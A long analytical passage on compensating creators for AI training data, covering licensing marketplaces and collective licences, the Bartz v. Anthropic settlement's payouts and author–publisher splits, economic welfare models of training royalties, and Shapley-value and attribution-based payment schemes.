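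So far, commissions matter less than the lack of sales. In Digiday's *People Inc.'s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*, Roberts, the company's chief innovation officer, described a boom in companies promising to sell publishers' content, but not yet in income from those sales. Developers can often still get the same pages free. The share of AI bots that bypass publishers' voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute. Blocking crawlers may therefore raise publishers' income more than lower commissions would.

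### Collective licences for text

Small publishers may find better customers among ordinary companies that use AI at work. A bank or drug company that wants its internal chatbot to search trade journals needs reliable text and a clear legal position, but cannot easily negotiate with hundreds of publishers. In Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*, executives of three licensing organisations describe how they serve this market.

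Factiva, a news database owned by Dow Jones, has permission from about 5,000 of its 30,000 publishers to license their articles for use in customers' AI systems. It logs each time one of these systems retrieves an article and pays the publisher for that use. Dow Jones also owns The Wall Street Journal, and Factiva's general manager says it never signs an AI deal for other publishers that it wouldn't sign for itself.

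The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) has added AI use to the licences it sells to companies. Publishers opt in, and CCC pays them every six months based on samples of what customers use. In 2024 it began covering AI systems that companies use internally, and it has since added a training licence for developers whose products serve outside customers. Authors' shares depend on their publishing contracts.

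The AI training licence from Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) could pay authors separately from their publishers, as the agency's photocopying licence does. The publishers' organisation, PLS, pays out over £50 million a year from all its collective licensing, half of it from corporate customers. Its chief executive, Tom West, told Digiday it was too early to say how much AI would add. He hopes to sell specialised collections to start-ups that build small models for particular industries, such as finance or horticulture.

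The RSL Collective also wants to negotiate with the large developers. Under the Really Simple Licensing standard, a website states its terms in a file that crawlers can read, and the collective can negotiate and collect royalties on behalf of many sites. A common format makes it cheaper to offer a licence, but developers can still refuse it. The media consultant David Buttle says in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* that publishers are fragmented, while the buyers are a handful of companies with enormous resources.

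### Who gets a seat at the table

In *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026), Radsch divides the market into large publishers with direct deals, publishers that sell through marketplaces, and a majority that receives nothing. The majority includes most local newspapers, ethnic and Indigenous media, and individual journalists. OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers, and Microsoft opened its marketplace with only eight, all of them invited.

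She argues that publishers are in a "double bind". AI answers reduce visits to their websites, so they need licensing income to replace lost advertising income. But Microsoft, for instance, runs a marketplace where they might earn that income and also makes AI products that take their readers. A company that is the main buyer in its own marketplace can set the rules and see every seller's prices.

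AI users became much less likely to click through to publishers' sites during 2025, even when the publisher had a direct deal. TollBit figures reported by Price show that the click-through rate fell from 8.8 to 1.3 per cent for publishers with deals, and from 0.8 to 0.27 per cent for those without. Publishers with deals still had nearly five times the rate of the others, so Radsch goes too far in concluding that the advantage of having a deal has essentially disappeared. But publishers that accepted a lower fee in the hope of more visitors have probably lost out.

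Price and the Open Markets Institute draw on the same report, which Radsch co-wrote, so their agreement with her adds no independent support. The report used more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. These people know the market well, but they would benefit from stronger rules for AI companies.

Michael Weinberg, a lawyer at New York University, thinks the direct deals harm everyone left out of them. Large media companies can threaten a lawsuit and attract public sympathy, so they can demand far more than their small part of the training data is worth. In his view, they will take most of the available licensing money before anyone else is paid.

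The prices of these deals clearly couldn't extend to everyone. Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million a year. Even if that bought 170 years of articles at today's rate of output, which is more than the paper has published, the text that Meta used to train Llama 3 would cost about $37 billion a year at the same price per word. Amazon is presumably also paying for current news, protection from lawsuits and the right to show extracts.

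It is less clear that the large deals take money from anyone else. They would if developers had a fixed licensing budget, but a developer that believes training is fair use wouldn't necessarily have paid a local newspaper anything. The deals could help small publishers, because evidence of a licensing market can weaken developers' fair use defence. Weinberg accepts this but sees it as another drawback, since he thinks training should be free and fears that only rich companies could afford licences.

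Publishers say that a market in professional work is workable. Stratton (2025), a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, makes this case in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*. The association has about 110 members, and a licence with one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles, compared with around 190,000 books in Books3, a pirated dataset that developers used for training. Agreements with 15 news groups would cover between 10 and 13 per cent of the web addresses in several early training datasets. Stratton adds that large technology companies can easily afford the fees. A British industry report, summarised in the Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026), forecast that the number of publishers selling AI licences would almost double during 2026.

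Stratton shows that developers could sign enough contracts to license a large amount of professional work, but not that those contracts would pay well. He quotes Meta's statement that training data is "highly substitutable" to reassure developers that they can manage without publishers who refuse. But as in music, sellers have less power to raise their prices when developers can replace them. His argument is also about publishers, and we can't tell from most of the contracts he counts what authors receive.

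Sag doubts that licensing deals could supply enough text for a training dataset, because the owners of large collections together hold too little. He and Stratton disagree less than it seems, because Stratton leaves aside blog posts, reviews and other amateur writing, which make up much of the web. If both are right, developers will pay publishers for professional work and use most amateur writing without paying.

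Smaller news publishers have better prospects of being paid when AI systems look up current articles than when they train on them. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, says the market for training licences is largely limited to famous news sources and companies such as Getty Images that own big collections. But a company whose chatbot retrieves articles may need licences from all news sources. A local paper may be the only source on a school board meeting, which gives it some bargaining power.

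Smith, the News/Media Alliance's general counsel, shares the U.S. Copyright Office's concern about fixing terms too early, and adds that a government scheme would bring administrative costs. Radsch warns that today's private terms will also be hard to change, and recommends a statutory licence that publishers could opt out of to make their own deals. If the publishers with the most valuable work opted out, the rest would have a less valuable catalogue to license and could be paid less, unless the law set the rate regardless of who took part.

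### The deals outsiders can see

The public deals are a poor sample of AI licensing. Of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues found, only 16 have any published price. Fifteen of these add up to $677.3 million, and News Corp's agreement accounts for 37 per cent of that. Most of the sellers are publicly listed companies, which have to tell investors about important sources of revenue. A small publisher that sold its archive for $5,000 would have no such duty. The average published price is therefore probably much higher than the average price of all deals.

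The total also mixes annual payments with multi-year ones, so it doesn't measure yearly income. It includes $72.8 million for health data, which has little to do with copyright.

Stratton suggests that AI developers license selectively, and sometimes privately, because evidence of a licensing market could weaken their fair use defence. He adds that they may call a contract an "access agreement" for the same reason. But a seller that gets a good price may want its competitors and shareholders to know.

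Public information is even less reliable on what creators get. Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to almost zero, but the only creator payment they could compare with the $677.3 million total was the $2,500 that one author gets from HarperCollins for one book. If 1,000 authors had accepted, they would have received $2.5 million, still less than half a per cent of the total. The list also records no revenue sharing for Shutterstock's sales or for Le Monde's deal with OpenAI, although both companies share some of the money. Creators therefore receive more than the list suggests, but nobody outside the companies can say how much more.

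There is also a bias in the other direction, because creators are most likely to see the terms of companies that asked their permission. The public learned HarperCollins's terms because the company needed authors' permission and their agents had to send them the offer. One author, the comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith, posted his offer online and called it "abominable". A publisher that doesn't need permission doesn't send authors such offers.

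## The Anthropic book settlement as a documented payout

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* compensates copyright owners for pirated copies of their books but gives Anthropic no licence to train on their books in future. In 2021 and 2022, the company downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Judge Alsup's fair use ruling did not excuse the piracy, and Anthropic settled in August 2025, a few months before the scheduled trial.

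The settlement is still the best-documented transfer of money from an AI developer to authors and publishers, because a judge had to approve the deductions and the rules for dividing the rest. Most of the figures come from the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in northern California, signed on 20 July.

Owners gave up their claims over copying that Anthropic did before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what its models produce and over anything it did from that date on. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it told the court that none of them were in the training data of its commercial models. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) nevertheless describes the money as payment for books that the company used to train Claude.

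### From seven million works to 449,731 claims

The two libraries held an estimated seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, a post on a blog that warns authors about bad deals. Many were duplicates, and many others failed the court's test. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and it had to have been registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. That left 482,460 works, about 7 per cent of the original number.

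An author owns her copyright whether or not she registers it, but American law allows statutory damages only for works registered in time. A court can award these damages without proof of loss. They usually start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Registration also gave the lawyers an official record of who owned each book.

The settlement administrator, JND, then had to find the owners. It collected contact details from more than 170 publishers, from writers' organisations and from commercial databases, and wrote to 594,945 possible owners. Its letters and emails reached people connected with 99.5 per cent of the works.

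Owners were slow to respond. On 19 March 2026, eleven days before the deadline, they had claimed 264,809 works, or 55 per cent, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. By mid-April they had claimed 440,490, or 91.3 per cent. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the owners' lawyers filed in September, gives a final count of 449,731, or 93.2 per cent. The Guild puts the typical claim rate in class actions at around 10 per cent.

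Each book needs only one claim, so an author who didn't file one can still receive her share if her publisher did. If the administrator can't reach her after reasonable efforts, she forfeits the share. Owners of another 1,802 works submitted 350 valid requests to leave the settlement and keep their right to sue. About 100 authors and publishers who left have since filed their own suits.

### What the lawyers and the administrator took

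The settlement agreement let the owners' lawyers request up to 25 per cent of the fund, or $375 million. They first asked for 20 per cent and then for 12.5 per cent, or $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even that would be a windfall and based the fee on their hours instead. They reported 34,381.6 hours, about a third of which they had yet to work, and at their usual rates these came to $27.1 million. She multiplied this by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk of earning nothing. The fee works out at about $2,950 an hour, and she is withholding a tenth of it until the lawyers account for the distribution.

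| Item | Amount | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500.00 million | 100% |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.56 million | 6.8% |
| Lawyers' past expenses | $2.64 million | 0.2% |
| Reserve for administration and other later costs | $18.22 million | 1.2% |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | $0.05 million | under 0.1% |
| Left for owners | $1,377.54 million | 91.8% |

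Dividing the last line by the 440,490 claims in the order gives $3,127 per work, which matches the figure in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). With the final count of 449,731, the payment falls to $3,063. Both figures fit the judge's estimate of about $3,000. If owners had claimed every eligible work, the payment would have been $2,855 per work, but the money for unclaimed works goes to the claimed ones. The Mechanical Licensing Collective plans to do much the same with unmatched song royalties.

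Interest adds a little more. The first instalment is $2,203.56 per work, about 70 per cent of the total. The second should be about $933 plus further interest, so the two together come to roughly $3,136. *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives a close estimate of $930 for the second instalment.

### How authors and publishers divide the payment

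The settlement pays the same amount for every claimed book, whatever its length or sales. For trade and university press books, the claim form offered an equal split between author and publisher, so an author with one such book should get about $1,568 before any agent's commission. Co-authors share the author's half. An author who self-published the book or has regained the rights from the publisher receives the full payment.

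Writer Beware traces the equal split to a common publishing-contract clause about sharing the proceeds of copyright suits. Authors or publishers could ask for a different division if their contract supported it. Because the administrator pays each side separately, a publisher can't keep the author's half to recover an advance.

Publishers are in the settlement because Alsup defined the class to include both legal and "beneficial" owners of the rights to a book. When an author gives a publisher exclusive rights in return for royalties, American law treats the publisher as the legal owner of those rights and the author as the beneficial owner. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* cites an observation by the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit, that nobody had asked for Alsup's exact definition.

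Many authors resent sharing the money with publishers, which they think lost far less from the piracy. But half is much more than an author's usual share of the money from a book sale. If the publishers had collected everything and paid an ordinary 10 per cent royalty, an author would have received about $314.

Textbook authors and their publishers had no default split. Most of their contracts have no standard rule for money from infringement suits, so each side had to state in good faith what it thought the contract gave it. *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026), from the Textbook & Academic Authors Association (TAA), reports that some authors found their publishers had claimed 85 to 100 per cent. At 85 per cent, the author would get about $470.

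Some publishers made concessions under pressure. Macmillan lowered its claim on educational works to 50 per cent. Publishers Weekly's *Sage Publishing Agrees to Send New Email to Authors* reports that the administrator also promised to tell Sage's authors that they could revise claims they had filed after the company's first email. The Authors Guild says other publishers had claimed 100 per cent by mistake and corrected their claims in September.

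If an author and publisher can't agree, they can take the dispute to Theodore Cheng, a special master the court appointed to decide such cases. Neither side can appeal his decisions. Publishing contracts submitted to him stay under seal, so the public won't see how individual contracts divide the money, even though this settlement is unusually open. In mid-November TAA said his procedure was still not final.

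### Objections and the court's answers

Authors, publishers and others filed 54 objections or comments. Martínez-Olguín rejected every objection.

Many objectors wanted more money. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, Anthropic could have owed $72 billion. The judge replied that $3,000 per work was four times the $750 that courts most often award, and about ten times the most authors would have received under the Google Books settlement, which a court rejected in 2011. The owners could also have lost at trial and received nothing, and a verdict in the billions might not have survived an appeal.

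Others, including Garzanti, Longanesi and several other Italian publishers, wanted a longer list of eligible books. So did authors with unregistered books and authors who disagreed with how the list treated books registered as a group. The judge answered that anyone whose book is not on the list can still sue. That right is worth little to the owner of an unregistered book. Without statutory damages, she would have to prove what the infringement cost her or earned Anthropic, and a lawsuit over one book could easily cost more than it recovered.

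Some of these authors lost their payment through a publisher's mistake. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Macmillan told authors that missing registrations were "largely our mistake" and promised to pay them what they would have received. The Authors Guild notes that an author may be able to sue for breach of contract if her publisher agreed to register the book and did not.

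Several objectors asked the court to make Anthropic delete its models, name its sources or join a licensing scheme. The judge said these requests went beyond what the case could provide. Two objected to how the settlement handles disputes, because it leaves out literary agents and because they feared the special master would favour publishers. The judge replied that she had checked his credentials and found no conflict of interest.

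The judge let the novelist Laura Esquivel and her co-author leave the settlement after the deadline. Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, said she couldn't understand the English notice and had suffered a stroke before she could respond.

Nobody appealed the settlement itself before the deadline. Three law firms that the judge excluded from the fee award filed two appeals, but these contested only the fees, so the payments could go ahead.

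### The first payments

The owners' lawyers had promised the first payments by 15 November 2026. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website later listed them for the week of 23 November, and only for books with no dispute over the split. The second instalment may follow fairly soon. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic's stock market listing in November moved the deadline for its last $450 million from September 2027 to 30 days after the listing.

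The British publisher Bloomsbury announced on 7 December that it had received £7.2 million (Ingham, *Bloomsbury receives £7.2m first payout from Anthropic settlement*, 2026), or $9.3 million (EconoTimes, *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*, 2026). In July, Bloomsbury told investors in *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved* that 14,087 of its titles were on the list. Half of the first instalment for that many titles would be $15.5 million, so Bloomsbury received about 60 per cent of what it might have expected. Some of its books are probably still in dispute, and authors may have recovered their rights in others.

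A book can be listed as disputed even when its author and publisher agree on how to split the payment. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained in October that the administrator still listed seven of her books as disputed, although she and her publisher had reported the same split.

### Which rules moved the most money

The effect of each rule depends on what would have replaced it. In the table, the comparisons for equal payment and the author's share are hypothetical, and all amounts are based on the $1.378 billion left for owners.

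| Rule or event | Alternative | Money that would have gone elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment for every title | Top 1% of titles take 11% | $138 million |
| Same payment for every title | Top 1% of titles take 54% | $730 million |
| Owners claimed 184,922 works after 19 March | No claims after that date | $566 million |
| Half to the author | Three-quarters to the author | Up to $344 million |
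| Lawyers' fee of 6.8% | The 12.5% they requested | $86 million |

The two alternatives to equal payment use the shares of copying levies that went to the best-paid 1 per cent of French book authors and songwriters. The lower figure is probably the better guide for books. Equal payment per title still pays some recipients more than others, because a prolific novelist collects for each of her books and a large publisher for thousands.

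The late claims cut the payment for each book claimed by 19 March from about $5,200 to $3,063. Reminders did not prompt all of these claims, since some owners would have filed at the last minute anyway. But at the 10 per cent response rate typical of class actions, the payment would have been more than $28,000 for each claimed book and nothing for the other 90 per cent. Finding the owners therefore greatly affected how widely the money was spread.

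The figure for the author's share is an upper limit because some books have no publisher to share with. If every book had a publisher and used the default split, authors would get $689 million, or 46 per cent of the fund. That is almost exactly the share that ASCAP's songwriters receive directly from what music users pay.

The judge's cut to the lawyers' fees had the smallest effect in the table. It added $191 per book, or about $96 for an author who splits the payment equally with her publisher.

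The registration requirement may have mattered more than any of these rules, but nobody has published a count of how many distinct books it excluded. It affected both how much Anthropic had to pay and who received the money. AI Law Wiki's *News-Anthropic-1.5B-Settlement-2026* (2026) describes extra payments Anthropic would have owed if more works had qualified. A longer list of qualifying works might therefore have cost Anthropic more without taking much from the owners already on it.

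### What a continuing scheme could copy

A licensing scheme would have no legal reason to exclude unregistered books, because it wouldn't be paying statutory damages. With a fixed pool, including them would reduce the payment for each registered book. If three million books shared the $1.378 billion, each would earn about $459. The scheme would still need a record of who owns each work. Most schemes would find this harder than the settlement did, because every eligible book had a registration and a standard number, which blog posts and photographs usually lack.

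The search for owners would be worth repeating, though its cost matters more when payments are small. The administrator expected to spend about $15 million, or $33 per claimed book, which is about 1 per cent of a $3,063 payment but two-thirds of a $50 one. An ongoing scheme could spread the cost over many years by keeping its list of owners up to date.

A licensing scheme could also easily copy the default split, which spares most authors and publishers from arguing over old contracts. The textbook disputes suggest what can happen without a default. Half may not be the right split for a licence, since the figure comes from clauses about lawsuits. If the scheme let contracts override the default, as the settlement does, publishers could write a smaller share for authors into new contracts.

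Equal payment per title would be riskier in a continuing scheme. The settlement covers books that Anthropic had already downloaded, so nobody could earn more by publishing another one. If a scheme paid for each new title every year, people would have a reason to split long books into short volumes or publish large numbers of machine-written books. To prevent this, the scheme would need a minimum length, a cap per author or evidence of readership, and each of those would change who gets the money.

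## Economic models of who gains from paying for training data

Accounts and court records can show where a payment went, but not how it changed prices or how much new work it led people to make. Economists estimate these effects with models that use equations to describe the choices of creators, AI companies and their customers. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned one from Christian Peukert of the University of Lausanne. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, Peukert (2025) concludes that a statutory licence would be best for society, although creators would earn far more by bargaining.

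### How a royalty pays for new works

Peukert separates the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying for existing works transfers money but can't add to their number, while paying for future works can persuade people to make more. AI needs new works because old ones go out of date. Several studies of stock photo sites found that contributions fell by about 20 per cent after a site used pictures for AI training or accepted AI-generated ones. Peukert accepts that these studies don't show whether lost income was the reason, so it is uncertain whether payment would reverse the fall.

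In the model, the value of AI to its users depends on both the stock and the flow:

**value of AI = σ^γ × D × μ^m**

D is the stock, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. The ratio μ compares the flow of new works with the number needed to replace outdated ones. When creators make enough new works, μ is 1 and AI keeps its full value. The exponents γ and m determine how much losing part of the stock or part of the flow lowers the value of AI. Peukert sets m at 0.5, so a 21 per cent shortfall in new works lowers that value by 11 per cent.

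AI companies pay creators a royalty, r, which is a percentage of their revenue. The price they charge users depends on r and on κ, which measures how competitive the AI market is on a scale from 0 to 1:

**price = value of AI × (1 − κ) ÷ (1 − κr)**

A higher royalty therefore raises the price. Creators receive what is left after overhead, τ:

**creators' pool = (1 − τ) × r × AI revenue**

Peukert sets overhead at 10 per cent, the average for the 19 European collecting societies whose accounts included a figure. The pool pays for new works until there are enough to keep AI up to date. Beyond that point, a higher royalty does not increase the value of AI.

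### What each group gains in a year

Peukert put numbers on the model using an experiment that offered Americans money to give up AI for a time. The yearly consumer surplus from AI, the value people get beyond what they pay, came to about $97 billion. People in six EU countries value digital services at about 64 per cent of the American level, so the European gain per person would probably be smaller.

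The table shows Peukert's results in billions of dollars a year. The AI companies' figure in the last row follows from the others.

| Rule | Users | AI companies | Creators, after the cost of new works | Overhead | Peukert's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence, rate best for society | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 3.8 | 84.6 |
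| Licensing market, rate best for creators | 25.0 | 0.6 | 43.0 | 5.0 | 63.6 |

Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion in royalties but spend all but $3 million of that making the extra works. They gain so little because Peukert looks for the lowest royalty that keeps enough new works coming.

A copyright exception that let developers train for free would produce a total of $79.8 billion. Adding a right to opt out would reduce that total to $73.9 billion, because developers would lose access to some existing works and still pay nothing towards new ones.

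The rules rank differently by total welfare than by creators' gains because Peukert counts a dollar the same whoever has it. Moving money from users to creators doesn't change the total by itself, but the higher price makes some people stop using AI, and the value they got from it is lost. If the licensing market with equal bargaining power replaced the statutory licence, creators would gain $32.2 billion, while users would lose $41.8 billion and AI companies would lose $1 billion. Someone who cared more about creators' incomes than about users' savings could reasonably prefer the market.

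### What drives the ranking

The royalty rates behind these results are very high. Overhead is 10 per cent of royalties, so overhead of $243 million means that AI companies pay $2.43 billion under the statutory licence. They keep $2.3 billion, so royalties are about half of their revenue, although Peukert calls the best rate modest. In the licensing market with equal bargaining power, the same calculation gives royalties of $38 billion, or 97 per cent of revenue. AI companies can survive on the remaining 3 per cent only because the equations leave out the costs of computing power and staff. GEMA, by comparison, asks music generators for 30 per cent.

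The licensing market does worse in these figures because AI costs users about 11 times as much as under the statutory licence, and they use about a quarter less of it. Peukert also warns that a market would leave developers with too few works, since bargaining with millions of owners is expensive. That shortage doesn't occur in these figures, because the royalty is so high that practically every creator opts in under the participation equation.

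The totals also appear to subtract overhead twice. The creators' $32.2 billion is what remains of the $38 billion after overhead and the cost of new works have already been subtracted. Users, AI companies and creators therefore have $88.4 billion between them, not $84.6 billion. The statutory licence still has the higher total, but by about $10.6 billion instead of $14.2 billion.

The $2.2 billion cost of new works is probably the weakest number. Peukert starts from an estimate that a song cost $1.14 to produce in 2011, or $1.64 at today's prices, and applies it to a stock of 404 units. The 404 comes from the $404 that the keenest users would want for giving up AI, not from a count of songs or books. A government therefore can't use the result to work out how much money authors need to keep writing. If new works cost 10 times as much, the royalty needed to pay for them would be about 93 per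 cent of AI revenue, and the statutory licence would differ little from the market.

The benefit of new works is uncertain too. Peukert assumes that a month's new works normally equal 1.5 per cent of the stock, and that without payment creators would make about a fifth fewer. The missing works equal only 0.3 per cent of the stock, yet the formula immediately reduces the value of AI by 11 per cent. At 0.3 per cent a month, the stock would take about three years to shrink by that much. The estimate of a fifth fewer works also comes from a single photo site, Unsplash, and may not hold for novels or journalism.

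Peukert says the numbers illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, and provides an online tool for trying other assumptions. One result that depends less on the exact figures is that, near the best rate, setting the royalty slightly too low does more damage than setting it slightly too high. A low royalty keeps new works from being made, while a high one mostly redistributes money. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err on the high side.

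### Whether users pay the royalty

Peukert argues that AI companies would pass most of the cost of a statutory royalty on to users. In the model, if developers could get the same up-to-date works for free, users would gain about $99.1 billion and AI companies $2.4 billion. Compared with that case, the royalty would cost users about $2.4 billion and AI companies $0.1 billion. Users would still do better than under a free exception, because the new works are worth more to them than the increase in price.

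This depends on κ, which Peukert sets at 0.988, close to perfect competition, because users seemed to get about $97 billion of value from AI while American revenue was only about $2.25 billion. Peukert estimated that revenue from the $12 billion a year that OpenAI then claimed worldwide. But a company may also charge little to attract users before raising its prices. If κ were 0.5 and the royalty 10 per cent, the same equations would put two-thirds of the loss on AI companies.

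Device prices in Spain did not fall when its copying levy ended, which is a reason for caution in predicting who would bear the cost of a training royalty. AI companies set prices in a very different market, and nobody has yet measured how they respond to a general training royalty. Shareholders could bear most of a tax on the revenue of highly profitable companies, while companies with thin margins would be more likely to pass a fee on to users.

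### When payment replaces sales

Peukert's model leaves out what creators earn by selling their work to the public. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) includes those sales and finds that payment can raise a creator's income while taking away her customers.

In one model, a platform such as Adobe Stock or Shutterstock sells creators' pictures and runs an image generator trained on them. Two creators, one better than the other, sell pictures there at the same price. Customers have different tastes, and each can buy a picture close to what they want or use AI to generate an exact match.

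If the platform pays nothing for training data, the weaker creator will leave and take her data with her unless her sales cover her costs. The platform therefore keeps human-made pictures cheap enough for some people to buy hers. If it must share its AI revenue with creators, that money covers her costs, so the platform can raise the price of human-made pictures and let her customers switch to AI while she keeps supplying training data.

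The table uses the paper's formulas and illustrative values, and assumes 1,000 potential customers. Income is in arbitrary units, before subtracting creators' costs.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI generator | 0 | 602 | 925 |
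| Weaker creator's income | 10 | 5 | 76 |
| Stronger creator's income | 35 | 37 | 90 |
| Platform's profit | 106 | 429 | 389 |

The AI generator's quality and cost are the same with or without payment, so the change comes entirely from the price of human-made pictures. Customers lose about 95 per cent of their consumer surplus when payment begins, because human-made pictures become expensive and the platform charges as much for an AI picture as it is worth to customers. The total gain to everyone still rises by about 5 per cent, because more people get exactly the picture they want.

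In this example the platform earns less when it pays, so it would pay only if the law required it. If creators' costs were higher, it might choose to pay. To keep the weaker creator through sales alone, it would then have to cut the price of human-made pictures further, which can cost it more than sharing the AI revenue.

The result is less general than the paper's title may suggest, because it depends on how easy the AI is to use and how creators share the money. In this example, if the effort of writing good prompts cancels out more than about two-thirds of an AI picture's value to customers, the weaker creator regains some of her sales. Equal shares keep her on the platform even if her pictures do little to improve the AI. If shares depend on contribution, her payment may no longer cover her costs, and Luo and colleagues don't work out what would happen then.

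The result also requires that the platform lose her data when she leaves. If its contract lets it keep using her old pictures, it has much less reason to protect her sales, even when it pays nothing. Many real licences probably work this way, since a finished AI model keeps working after the licence ends. More of the displacement would then happen even without payment, so payment would cause less of it. The economic model also fits a company that sells creators' work alongside its own AI much better than it fits OpenAI's relationship with a novelist.

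Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, reaches a more hopeful result with a different model of a platform, which assumes that creators choose between making something by hand and generating it for free. Without intervention, AI material floods some parts of the platform while other tastes go unserved, and people use the platform less. Extra payments for valuable material encourage more work by hand and can raise the platform's profit, even if the platform doesn't detect AI material. Chaimanowong's platform pays for new material that its audience lacks, rather than for training data that the platform already wants, as in Luo and colleagues' model.

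### Dividing the pool by contribution

Shutterstock's fund pays contributors according to how much of their work was in the datasets the company sold. Many economists would prefer to pay them according to how much their work improved the result. The usual way to calculate this is the Shapley value, from the theory of how partners should share a joint gain.

Suppose an AI service would earn $60 if it trained only on Ana's work, $40 if it trained only on Ben's, and $80 with both. If Ana joins first, she adds $60 and Ben adds $20. If Ben joins first, each adds $40. The Shapley value is the average amount each person adds over the two orders, so Ana gets $50 and Ben gets $30, which adds up to the full $80.

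With more creators, the method averages over every possible order. For n creators, creator i receives:

**φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [V(S + i) − V(S)]**

The sum covers every group S that leaves out creator i, where s is the size of the group and V is what the service earns from a group's work. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make the rule attractive. The rule pays out the whole amount, pays equal contributors equally, and pays nothing to those who add nothing. If the service does two tasks, a creator's payment from the combined earnings equals the sum of her payments for each task.

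The rule can still be unfair because contributors can increase their share by submitting copies. Suppose Ana's and Ben's works are interchangeable, and the service earns $60 whether it uses one or both. Each gets $30. If Ben submits the same work again under another name, the rule splits the $60 three ways, so he collects $40 and Ana gets $20. A scheme would need to detect copies before calculating payments, which would be difficult because the web is full of reposted and lightly rewritten text.

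The calculation also takes a lot of computation because it needs a value for every possible group of creators, which means more than a million groups for 20 creators and more than a billion for 30. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* reduces the work by sampling 64 random orders and training small stand-in models. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a second model to predict the values, but has not applied this to generative AI. It notes that retraining large generative models takes too much computation and that it is hard to decide what V should measure. For example, a novelist's work might add little to a model's test scores but a great deal to the quality of its fiction.

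Chaimanowong considers Shapley payments practical only for dividing money among a few large data providers. That would suit record labels and publishers, each of which could count as one contributor. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), a company called Parallel already uses estimated Shapley values in Index, a service that pays publishers and other sources when AI agents look up and use their work, but not for training.

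### Royalties or flat fees

Attribution scores contain errors, and a royalty based on them passes those errors on to the creator as unpredictable income. *What's a Credit Worth?* recommends a royalty where attribution is precise and a flat fee where it is noisy. The recommended royalty rate is:

**royalty rate = informativeness of the score ÷ the creator's aversion to risk**

Informativeness is close to 1 when the scores track a catalogue's true contribution and close to 0 when they are mostly noise. The royalty is a share of the revenue that the score attributes to the catalogue. If informativeness is 0.05 and risk aversion is 2, the royalty rate is 2.5 per cent, and a flat fee makes up most of the payment.

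The researchers trained an audio generator on 22 artists' catalogues. To measure each catalogue's true contribution, they retrained the model without each catalogue in turn and compared the effect on 200 generated pieces with the scores from two attribution methods. At most one of the 22 catalogues had a score precise enough for a royalty to be the better choice. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that generates written music, no artist's score was precise enough. The signal-to-noise ratio would have to be 25 to 40 times higher to achieve half the benefit of perfect attribution.

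The two audio methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in size by a factor of roughly 1,000. For some catalogues, one method found a positive contribution and the other a negative one. A ranking can be good enough for research, but it doesn't determine how much to pay each artist.

However, the paper proves that a company interested only in its own profit would always offer a flat fee, because with a royalty it would have to compensate the creator for the risk. The royalty is better only if somebody, such as a regulator, also values matching payment to contribution. The recommended rule may also favour labels, because a label with thousands of artists can tolerate uncertain income better than a single singer can. The label would therefore get a higher royalty rate and more of the gain if AI revenue grew.

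### How accurate attribution is

Many methods for tracing a model's output to its training data use influence functions, which estimate how the output would change if one work counted for slightly more in training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common test of these methods, in which researchers retrain a model on random parts of the data and check whether the method predicts how its outputs change. But chance also affects training, so two models trained on the same data can differ, and a method may be predicting changes that the data didn't cause. The paper's own test uses a model trained on invented facts, so the researchers know exactly which documents each fact came from.

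It is hard to trace a model's ability to write a convincing love scene to particular novels. Thousands of them may have contributed, and leaving out any one might make no measurable difference.

*Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) reviews research that found attribution noisy, unstable and seldom reliable. A few unusual texts can dominate the scores, partly because the method adds up the effects of every token in a text. Works used early or late in training can have an outsized effect on the model, so an author's payment could depend on when the developer used her book. Researchers have also shown that an attacker who knows the details of a simple classifier can raise the influence scores of chosen data.

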